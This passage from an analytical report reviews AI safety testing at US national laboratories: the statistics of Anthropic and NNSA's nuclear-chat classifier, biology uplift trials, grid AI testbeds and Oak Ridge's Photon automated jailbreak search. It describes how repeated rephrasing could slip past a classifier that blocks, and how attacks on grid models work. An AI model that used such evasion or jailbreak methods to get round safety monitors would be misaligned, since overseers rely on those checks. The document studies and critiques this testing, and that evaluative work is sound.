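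If the percentages describe that set, the approximate counts can be calculated from them. There were no false alarms, so every error was a miss. Misses were 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were concerning. Twelve misses and a total of between 312 and 319 prompts best fit the description "more than 300", since eleven misses would imply a total below 300 and thirteen would imply about 340. The table shows one set of counts that reproduces all three published percentages.

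| | Classifier flagged it | Classifier let it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All prompts | 219 | 97 | 316 |

The classifier missed twelve of about 231 harmful prompts, so its true miss rate for prompts like these is probably between 3 and 9 percent. The original version of Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* incorrectly reported that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2 percent of harmless conversations. The corrected version gives 5.2 percent as the share of harmful conversations that the classifier failed to flag.

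The absence of false alarms is only limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because there were so few harmless prompts. If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that *N* harmless prompts all pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, since a higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. For large *N*, this bound is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

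With 85 harmless prompts, the bound is 3/85, or about 3.5 percent. A single false alarm would have raised it to about 5.5 percent. At 3.5 percent, a million harmless conversations about nuclear matters would produce 35,000 false alarms. The true number could be far lower, even close to zero, but the test can't rule out 35,000. Anthropic's post therefore overstated the result by suggesting that the system "would not flag" legitimate discussions.

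The bound matters because real misuse is rare. If 100 genuine attempts at misuse were hidden among the million harmless conversations, the classifier would catch about 95. At the upper bound of the false-alarm rate, reviewers would face some 35,000 flagged conversations, of which fewer than three in a thousand would be genuine. At a rate of one in 10,000, they would face about 195, and half would be genuine. To distinguish these two cases with synthetic prompts, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless ones without a false alarm.

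The headline accuracy figure has a similar weakness. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, far more than in any real stream of conversations. A program that never flagged anything would catch nobody, yet it would be 99.99 percent accurate on the imaginary traffic above, compared with only 27 percent on Anthropic's test. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are much more informative than accuracy.

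These calculations also assume that the test prompts resemble real ones and that Anthropic did not tune the classifier on the prompts used for the final score. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic described repeated rounds of refinement but did not say in its post whether the published percentages came from prompts it had not used in that refinement. If they did not, the percentages probably overstate the classifier's accuracy somewhat.

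### The classifier on live conversations

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on part of its live traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company did not say how much of the traffic, and Axios called it a limited amount. The classifier can catch only attempts in the traffic it reads, so if it read one conversation in ten, it could detect at most about 9.5 percent of isolated attempts.

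The classifier soon produced false alarms. During a period of tension in the Middle East, many people asked Claude about nuclear weapons because the subject was in the news, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic has a second tool, which it calls hierarchical summarization, that examines a group of flagged conversations together. This made it clear that the conversations were about current events, and the company dismissed them. Anthropic has not published the number of false alarms from this period or the share that the second tool cleared.

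The evidence that the classifier catches real danger is weaker. It flagged deliberately alarming prompts that Anthropic's own red teamers sent during routine testing. Some of them did not know the classifier was running, so they had not shaped their prompts to suit it. However, such prompts tend to be easier to spot than those of a patient specialist who hides each question inside a plausible engineering problem. Anthropic also did not report how many prompts got through.

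Accounts differ on what happens after the system flags a conversation. In a trade newsletter article, *NNSA teams up with AI company*, Salem (2025) reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations, but Anthropic's post described monitoring, in which the system marks a conversation for further review. A false alarm under blocking leaves a user without an answer, such as a student with a coursework question, while under monitoring the company spends time on the review and the user loses some privacy.

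Blocking and monitoring also work differently against repeated attempts. Suppose the classifier misses 5.2 percent of concerning prompts and each attempt is independent. Someone who rephrased a blocked question twenty times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one version through. Under monitoring, repeated attempts make detection more likely, because the chance that the classifier misses three in a row is about one in 7,000. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who finds phrasing that the classifier overlooks may be able to reuse it. But the calculation suggests that a classifier with a 5 percent miss rate is more useful for identifying suspicious accounts than for withholding any particular answer.

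### How much could a chatbot add to the danger?

It is reasonable to doubt that this testing addresses a serious threat. The basic science of nuclear weapons is 80 years old, and much of it is in textbooks. In the 1960s Lawrence Livermore, one of the Department's own laboratories, hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secrets, and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. They had a credible design in about three years. A chatbot that explains the same physics might therefore add little.

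But those physicists had doctorates and worked on the problem for years. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025 concerned people with far less training, so testers need to know whether a model could take such a person as far as the Livermore team got, or get a trained team there in weeks. The Livermore experiment is a good baseline for measuring uplift, and it suggests that testers should concentrate on how much time and skill a model saves. An uplift trial would measure this better than red teaming, but no one has published one for nuclear weapons, and the subject makes one awkward to run even in secret.

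A stronger objection is that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large industrial plants to produce and which no chatbot can supply. The Manhattan Project spent more than 90 percent of its money on factories and on producing these materials, and less than 10 percent on developing the weapons. On this view, guarding stockpiles reduces the danger more per dollar than questioning Claude does.

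This objection is largely right about terrorists who want a nuclear explosion. It is weaker for radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need no plutonium or enriched uranium. NNSA's remit covers these too. The objection is also weaker for a government that already has an enrichment programme, because it may lack exactly the design knowledge that a model could provide. Anthropic's higher threshold addressed this case. Having a few specialists question a model costs little compared with securing nuclear sites, so the government does not really have to choose between them.

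A clean result would also be hard to interpret. Companies train their models mainly on public text, so a model may never have been trained on a weapon secret. If NNSA finds that Claude reveals nothing, the safeguards might be good, or Claude might have had no secrets to reveal. The case for testing each new generation is that models are getting better at combining scattered facts and reasoning from them, and might one day reach a classified conclusion from unclassified premises, which only people who already know the conclusion would recognise.

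Few people outside the partnership can check its results, which is a lasting weakness in a government programme. The framework that federal agencies finished in August 2026 for reviewing models' cyber capabilities is also confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place. Unlike the framework's confidentiality, nuclear secrecy has a clear basis in law. Officials with the right clearances, including some members of Congress, could also in principle examine NNSA's work, but whether any of them has done so is not public.

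Finally, a classifier protects only the service that runs it. Someone blocked from using Claude this way can use another company's model, or download an open-weight model and run it unmonitored on a private computer. Anthropic offered its approach to other companies partly for this reason, but sharing it does nothing about downloaded models. NNSA could help with those only by testing them before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

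### What other developers do

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a Forum group that aims to give members a common understanding of nuclear and radiological threats, ways to test for them, and safeguards. The group includes company staff and outside specialists in nuclear security, nonproliferation and disarmament.

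The Forum warns that it will publish little, and only after expert review. It cites information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous once it spreads, and attention hazards, meaning the risk of pointing malicious people towards an idea they had overlooked. In December 2025 the Forum's page on the group listed no publications of its own, only a link to the Axios story about Anthropic's classifier. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any other company has adopted the classifier or something like it.

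OpenAI also works closely with the weapons laboratories, but its staff check how the laboratories use its models, whereas in NNSA's work with Anthropic, government staff check the model. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI's models run on the Venado supercomputer under a January 2025 agreement to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its most advanced systems. The uses include a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to secure nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI said that its own researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on AI safety.

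The laboratories can still learn a good deal about a model's strengths and errors from this kind of use. But a scientist who wants help with a calculation is not trying to make the model misbehave, and has no reason to record what an amateur could learn from it. Putting a model on a classified computer removes one practical obstacle to red teaming it, but the agreement as OpenAI announced it did not include NNSA tests of its models for nuclear misuse.

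In system cards from early 2025, OpenAI reported testing its models' nuclear knowledge with unclassified questions and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's collaboration. In April 2025 it revised its safety framework, moving nuclear and radiological risks from the group with formal thresholds to a group of subjects for further research. Membership in the Forum is not evidence that NNSA has tested the models of Google or the other members. An agency that could test every major developer's models could compare them, which an arrangement with one company does not allow.

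### Did the 2026 dispute interrupt the testing?

Early in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon for reasons unrelated to nuclear testing. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It later demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* account that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack on the United States.

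The government then took two steps that affected NNSA differently. At the end of February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that federal rules created for the danger of sabotage by an adversary. The formal designation is dated 4 March, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and lawmakers had official notice a day later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

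The designation probably had little direct effect on nuclear testing. Hegseth at first announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. That could have caused trouble at the laboratories, because Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs Sandia, is also a large military supplier. The formal notice was narrower. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the notice covers Claude only where customers use it as a "direct part of" their military contracts. NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, and testing Claude for dangerous knowledge is not part of a Pentagon contract.

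Trump's order was the bigger threat because it applied to every agency. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The order was plainly about agencies that used Claude as a tool, so officials could have argued that testing Claude to protect the public from it should continue. But an order to stop working with a company's technology would make a cautious official hesitate, and the testers needed a classified copy of Claude, which itself counted as government use. The phase-out period ended in late August 2026. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has publicly said how the review ended or whether the testing continued.

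Other agencies were working with Anthropic again well before then. In June a US official told the Associated Press that the company had joined intelligence agencies in tests of Mythos, its strongest model at hacking, and that the model had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours (NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). These tests concerned cybersecurity and, as far as is known, did not involve NNSA, but they show that the February order did not stop national security agencies from using an Anthropic model when they wanted it strongly enough.

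According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House led a thaw in relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, but a new clash followed in June. The administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by switching them off for everyone. By late July, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as available to the general public.

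The only other evidence comes from system cards published before and after the dispute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, about three weeks before Trump's order, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, has no such heading, and the card's weapons section covers only chemical and biological weapons.

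This does not necessarily mean that the testing had stopped, because Anthropic had changed its thresholds in the meantime. The February card refers to a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the July card has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. Once its formal thresholds no longer covered nuclear weapons, the company had less reason to report on them for each model, whether or not NNSA was still running tests. Anthropic's page about the Genesis Mission calls the classifier one of the company's "past projects" with the Department, but that most likely means only that the two sides had finished building it.

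The order, which arose from a dispute over military contracts, probably disrupted the government's best-known nuclear testing of AI for at least some weeks. The Department was reviewing every use of Claude, and no presidential instruction to NNSA to test models overrode the order to stop.

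## Other AI evaluation and safety research at the laboratories

Testing AI models for nuclear risks is the laboratories' most distinctive work on AI and the work they publish least about. Scientists at Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest have also tested commercial models on tasks that resemble parts of a biological or cyber attack. Livermore, Sandia and other laboratories test whether AI is secure and reliable enough for the power grid. Oak Ridge studies the ways many kinds of AI models fail when attacked.

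### A biology experiment with ten beginners

In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a joint study of how much AI helps people in a physical laboratory. They planned to watch experts carry out and troubleshoot safe, standard procedures with help from GPT-4o, a model that could see their work through a camera and talk to them. Los Alamos assigned the study to a new unit, the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group.

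The full results took 17 months to appear, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The study tested beginners using OpenAI's reasoning model o1, instead of experts using GPT-4o. The researchers changed models because of early trials, in which volunteers found the camera and voice distracting and mostly fell back on written instructions. GPT-4o also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. That problem seemed to go away with o1, but some people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

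Studying beginners fits the danger the team had in mind, a lone person with little training. It does not show how much a model helps someone who already knows the work, which the 2024 plan was meant to find out. Trained biologists have fewer steps to learn, so they may be the first people a model could enable to build a weapon.

The team chose biology partly because materials are a weaker barrier there than in nuclear weapons. Living organisms reproduce, and people with modest resources can buy the equipment to grow them. The usual obstacle for an untrained person is a lack of practical skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether AI helps people carry out a plan, whereas earlier studies had mostly examined whether it helps them write one.

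Researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and split them at random into two groups of five. One group could use o1 and the internet, and the other could use the internet but no AI. Everyone had the same harmless task, which was to put a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (the substance from which the body makes insulin) and prepare a sample. The work took three days, each day's step depended on the one before, and everyone could try twice. The team then checked the samples for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass.

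| | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sample contained proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The o1 group did better on every measure, but with only ten people in total, this is very weak evidence that the model helped. If the model made no difference, its users would still be at least this far ahead by chance about a quarter of the time on first attempts, and half the time on each of the other two measures. With five people in each group, the o1 group would have needed a lead of four people for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

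The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the internet group's successes. Its text reports one extra success on second attempts, which would make the total two of five, but gives the total as three. The figures above follow the participant-by-participant record, which lists two extra successes.

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for significant results, and called it a pilot whose results were "consistent with" uplift. Five months before the paper came out, Los Alamos National Laboratory had made a stronger claim in a publicity piece, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), writing that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

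Help from specialists also made the groups harder to compare. An expert helped participants who got stuck, for example with wording another prompt, and those who failed got brief guidance before their second attempt. This let the researchers observe people at more of the steps, but a lone attacker would not have such help. It probably raised the internet group's success rate and so reduced any advantage the model might have given. The team concluded that its task was too easy to measure uplift well, because most people could do it without AI.

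### What a larger trial adds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run outside the national laboratories. In the summer of 2025, 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and the other half had only the internet.

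Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people with AI would be expected to finish compared with five without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The results for the intermediate steps were more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and someone who fails early can't pass later ones. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the AI of mid-2025 may have helped beginners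 a fair amount or not at all, but it probably did not make them three times as likely to succeed.

Romero-Severson and colleagues had recommended dividing a task into separate stages, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next. The larger trial supports recording partial progress. It gives less support to their other main recommendation, that uplift researchers should give up formal hypothesis tests and concentrate on describing what people do. Description did reveal the red-button problem, which no success rate would have shown. But a government deciding whether a model is dangerous needs some idea of the size of the effect. The 153-person trial provided an upper limit, which ten participants were too few to establish.

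Their rule of thumb for the number of participants is also doubtful. They suggest dividing one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If a determined attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up, the group using AI should have about 100 people, which they reason is enough to detect a success that happens 1 percent of the time. But a group of 100 would have no successes at all more than a third of the time (0.99^100 is about 0.37). And one success in 100 would show little without a control group, since a beginner without AI might occasionally succeed too.

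Because the model made mistakes about particular machines, the pilot's researchers suggested that AI companies might limit misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment. This would also frustrate students, and it might not prevent much misuse, because people can watch videos of how a machine works. Both groups in the larger trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model.

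Experiments like these can't keep up with the release of new models. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimated that planning, ethical review, the experiment and the analysis take weeks to months, and OpenAI had moved on from o1 well before their paper appeared. They proposed running a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps, and then building automated tests of those points for every new model. The laboratories seem well suited to running the expensive trials. The automated tests would still need periodic checks against people, because a beginner may be unable to follow a procedure that a model describes perfectly.

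The biology study shows that a laboratory can test whether a commercial model is dangerous without an order from the President or a paying customer. Los Alamos funded the study through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, which pays for research the laboratory chooses itself. OpenAI provided technical advice and access to its models, but this modest dependence did not stop the researchers from reporting the model's mistakes.

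### Re-enacting a cyberattack with Claude

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is an experiment that Pacific Northwest ran in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, although its purpose was defence. In adversary emulation, defenders re-enact a known attack on a copy of their own network, see which parts their alarms miss, fix the gaps and run the attack again. The process is slow because an expert has to work out each step from a written report. Pacific Northwest's researchers built software around Claude that turned plain-English instructions into sequences of actions on a computer network, and used it on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant.

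Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports an estimate by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that using Claude cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. When one of the researchers' tools failed during a run, Claude switched to another known method. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) has since presented ALOHA, a tool that uses generative AI to reconstruct a reported attack so that defenders can test it and update their protections.

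If "several weeks" means two 40-hour weeks, three hours is about 27 times faster. But no human team did the same job for comparison, and the estimate apparently leaves out the time spent building the software. Anthropic did not publish the number of runs or the share that succeeded. The experiment shows that specialists with good tools can work much faster with a model, but not what a person without those specialists could do, which is the more worrying question for a company deciding whether to release a model.

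The result is still relevant to the danger, because a model that rebuilds an old attack in an afternoon for a defender could do the same for an attacker who got hold of similar software. The result also supports part of the Department's claim, since Anthropic acknowledged that an AI company would not have had such a realistic place to test. But the Energy Department supplied only the people, because Pacific Northwest operates the simulated plant for a programme of CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency.

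Neither experiment touched chemical weapons, a subject on which CAISI has a benchmark.

### AI for the power grid

Utilities increasingly use AI to forecast demand and spot faults, and mistakes by these systems can overload lines or cause blackouts. The Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) funds most of the laboratories' publicly announced testing in this field through its AI-FORTS programme (Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems). According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the programme dates from 2024 and aims to protect the grid from attackers who use AI, use AI for defence, and secure the AI that energy companies install.

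Livermore built the first of the new testbeds, Mjölnir. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced it in April as a platform where utilities, technology vendors and researchers can upload an AI model and attack it. For example, if a utility uploads a model that predicts the next day's electricity demand, an attacker might slightly alter the weather data it receives so that the forecast is badly wrong while the input still looks normal. An attacker might also question the model repeatedly to recover private customer records from its training data. Mjölnir measures how often such attacks work and how the model performs after something has failed, so that buyers can compare products on the same tests.

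Mjölnir suits the specialised models that utilities own or can copy, but it suits the leading chatbots less well because a utility that subscribes to a commercial model has no copy to upload. In July 2026 the Department therefore released a second Livermore testbed, Stormbreaker (Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). It tests large language models and AI agents in power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

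Stormbreaker's designers start from the fact that an agent's score depends on much more than the model. The instructions, the user's prompts, the guidance it gets on particular skills, its tools and the network it works on all matter. A conventional benchmark swaps one model for another and holds everything else fixed, so it can mistake a badly equipped model for a weak one. Stormbreaker has two methods for avoiding this:

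- In configuration transfer, the tester changes one or more of these components and measures the effect. A tester might give the same agent a better network map and see whether it now finds a fault it had missed.
- In limit discovery, the tester makes a task harder until the agent fails. An agent that can isolate a fault among ten substations might manage fifty and fail at two hundred.

Thorough testing of this kind can require thousands of runs. Three versions of each of the five components give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 2,430 runs per model if each combination is run ten times. Changing one component at a time from a fixed starting point needs only 11 combinations, or 110 runs, but misses effects that appear only when two components change together, such as a new tool that helps only if the instructions mention it.

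Stormbreaker can also test how useful an agent would be to someone attacking the grid, which makes it closer than Mjölnir to the dangerous-capability testing that the White House assigned to the NSA and others in June 2026. But the Department offers it to utilities, grid operators, vendors and laboratories, and has not presented it as a pre-release check on models.

Sandia's contribution, STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems), is at an earlier stage. It is one of four CESER-funded Sandia projects, according to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (August 2026). The team plans to put AI into emulated energy systems, which are software copies that behave like the real equipment, and simulate attacks on them. It will also design experiments large enough to measure the uncertainty in the results.

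That emphasis on statistics is welcome, because small tests of AI systems are easy to overinterpret. If an attack works in two of 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent, and a utility could reasonably treat those two risks quite differently. If it works in 20 of 200, the range shrinks to about 6 to 15 percent.

The other three Sandia projects mostly use AI for defence and test it along the way:

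- CyPhyAI is meant to detect attacks and choose the response, and may carry it out without waiting for a person.
- CALYPSO will explain the causes of an alarm and tell operators how confident it is, so that they have some basis for trusting it.
- GANDALF will use language models to find anomalies in grid data. Its team also plans to measure hallucinations, the false statements that such models present as fact.

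The testing matters for a system like CyPhyAI because an AI that can act on the grid by itself might stop an attack within seconds, but could also disconnect healthy equipment after a false alarm. Sandia could use STAISYS to measure how often that happens, although it has not announced plans to do so.

The programme's most concrete figures come from C2E2, an earlier Sandia project. According to ExecutiveGov, the Department claims that C2E2 detects and locates cyber threats with 95 percent accuracy and cut data preparation from about two months to a few hours. As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, the accuracy figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

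Idaho National Laboratory has a project for testing AI on the grid, TAIGR, and can use a full-scale experimental power grid. The article *TAIGR* quotes a senior official of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, who calls the work essential. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado red-teams AI models that a group of laboratories, companies and universities is developing to protect solar panels, batteries and other small power sources from attack.

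The Department published no results for any model when it launched Mjölnir and Stormbreaker, and Sandia has so far described only what STAISYS is meant to do. Caution is reasonable because a public list of weaknesses in one utility's software would help attackers, and the testbeds are only months old. But the Department advertises Mjölnir as a way to compare products, and small utilities without the staff to run their own tests would benefit most from published comparisons. The Department could release average results for types of model, or name products only after their makers have fixed the faults.

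### Oak Ridge and the search for weaknesses

Oak Ridge National Laboratory does the laboratories' most visible research on how AI models fail in general. In September 2023 it announced the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER), which addresses threats that come with the spread of AI, in *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*. Prasanna Balaprakash, who directs the laboratory's wider AI programme, explained the reasoning in its *Turning AI into something we can trust* (2025), arguing that AI could transform science and national security but is held back by its energy use and its lack of safety, security and trustworthiness.

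The center's main tool for testing at scale is Photon, which searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse). Oak Ridge's researchers adapted it from DeepHyper, their program for finding the best settings for a neural network. DeepHyper tries many combinations of settings and concentrates on the promising ones. Photon uses the same method to find the attack settings that work best against a model.

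The search begins by trying attacks that other researchers have published on the target model. It then refines whatever works, while part of it keeps looking for weaknesses of a different kind. Otherwise it might produce thousands of variations on one attack and miss a worse one. The attacking programs share their findings directly with each other, not through a central manager, so none has to wait for instructions. The search ends when further attacks no longer make the model perform worse.

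Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* reports that Photon can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on the Frontier supercomputer, and that it kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95 percent of the time. A person writing one prompt a minute would need about six months of full-time work to write 60,000.

Those numbers measure speed, but the laboratory's announcement doesn't name the target model or give a success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether Photon finds weaknesses that a smaller, cleverer search would miss. Testing at this speed also makes grading the bottleneck, since something has to decide which of 60,000 answers an hour are dangerous. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless answers, it could produce up to 600 false leads an hour. In tests involving nuclear weapons, that would be far too many for the few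 cleared specialists to read.

Access to models also limits Oak Ridge's testing. The lab can copy an open-weight model onto Frontier and attack it at full speed. To do the same with the strongest commercial models, it would probably need a copy from the developer, as NNSA did with Claude.

The center also studies AI systems other than chatbots. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists four research pillars: security assessments of whole AI systems, including their hardware, data and human operators; large-scale testing; research on vulnerabilities; and small models that run on simple chips in the field. The center's researchers apply these to satellite images, drones, cyber defence and the systems that international monitors use to detect nuclear proliferation. For example, a pattern painted on a roof may cause a model that identifies vehicles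 in satellite images to fail, and exploiting that weakness requires no knowledge of weapons.

All of this work concerns robustness, which is whether a model keeps working properly when someone tries to make it fail. The center says little about interpretability or alignment research when describing itself. Alignment research asks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, even without an attacker. Photon would be of little use against a model that cheats on tasks of its own accord, because it searches for prompts that cause harm, not for bad behaviour under ordinary prompts. Of the work described here, Sandia's plans to explain alarms and measure hallucinations come closest to interpretability, but they are meant for people who need to trust one particular tool.

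### How much of the work concerns frontier models

On the public record, safety research on frontier models is a minor part of the laboratories' AI evaluation and safety work outside nuclear testing. Only the Los Alamos study set out to measure whether a frontier model could give a person a dangerous skill, and it had ten participants. Pacific Northwest used a frontier model to help defenders. Photon and Stormbreaker could test the strongest models, but neither has a published result for one. The rest of the work is assurance, which aims to establish that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use.

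Most of that assurance is for private utilities and their suppliers, and some is for the Department's own systems. A utility wants to know whether a program will work on its network and resist attack, while a government worried about a new model wants to know what strangers could do with it. Some methods, especially Stormbreaker's, are useful for both questions, but a good record on the first is only indirect evidence of skill at the second.

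This estimate could be too low. The weapons laboratories may do more in secret, as the nuclear testing shows, and laboratory scientists publish technical papers on machine learning that never get a press release. The announcements of the grid testbeds and Sandia's projects also omit budgets, so it is impossible to compare the kinds of work by cost.

Funding sources suggest where the Department's priorities lie. AI-FORTS has a sponsoring office and is included in the Department's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which proposes to shift cybersecurity research further towards AI. The Los Alamos biology study relied on the laboratory's discretionary funds, and its researchers concluded that it might take a consortium to run experiments large enough to settle the question.

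## What the laboratories' supercomputers could do for AI testing

The Department owns three of the world's four fastest supercomputers. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all at national laboratories, rank second to fourth on the November list from TOP500 (2026), behind the Chinese machine LineShine. The Department cites this computing power as one reason for it to have a leading part in AI testing. But the ranking measures a kind of arithmetic that AI hardly uses, and testing a model takes far less computing than building one.

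### The machines

A supercomputer is thousands of computers, called nodes, linked by a fast network so they can work on one problem together. Most of its speed now comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips AI companies also use. The table lists the machines that matter most for AI.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Status in late 2026 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | AMD MI300A | Running | Classified |
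| Venado | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Grace Hopper | Running | Classified |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | Running | Open research |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel GPU Max | Running | Open research |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X (over 4,000) | Opened in November 2026 | Open research, paid use |
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA Blackwell (10,000) | Accounts conflict | Open research |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA Vera Rubin (100,000) | Planned | Open research, probably paid use |
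| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Planned | Open research |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery due in 2028 | Open research |

NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* described Equinox in May 2026 as "being stood up now", but in late June Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as in the planning stages. Doudna will have a smaller early-access system called Cech, according to a timeline that the DOE Office of Science presented in March. Los Alamos expects two more NVIDIA-based machines, Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for open research, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

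The last column of the table matters most for nuclear testing. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs both Lux and Frontier, says the two have the same security controls, which permit export-controlled data. The facility plans stricter controls that would also permit health records and data covered by the arms-export rules. Neither set of controls permits classified information. A tester could therefore use Lux to measure a model's hacking skill or its knowledge of published biology, but could not enter Restricted Data to check an answer about weapon design. The Department has El Capitan and Venado for that work.

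### Why the same machine has several speeds

Scientific simulations normally store each number in 64 binary digits, or bits, a format called FP64, which keeps about 16 significant digits. A program that simulates an explosion in millions of small steps needs that precision, because rounding errors can grow from one step to the next.

AI models can use much less precise numbers. A model multiplies large tables of values, and small errors in individual values mostly cancel out. AI chips can therefore use 8-bit numbers (FP8) or even 4-bit ones (FP4). Common versions of these formats round π to 3.25 and 3, respectively. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so the same chip can process many more of them each second.

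An exaflop is a billion billion (10^18) operations a second. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a huge set of equations in FP64. El Capitan reached 1.809 exaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). In the June 2025 edition, Frontier reached 1.353 and Aurora 1.012, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*.

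Lux shows how much the format matters. According to the Oak Ridge facility, its theoretical peak is 0.317 exaflops in FP64, 20 in FP8 and 40 in FP4, so the same chips have a peak 126 times as high in FP4 as in FP64. Lux reached only 0.221 exaflops on Linpack and ranked 14th, but that result is a poor guide to its value for AI.

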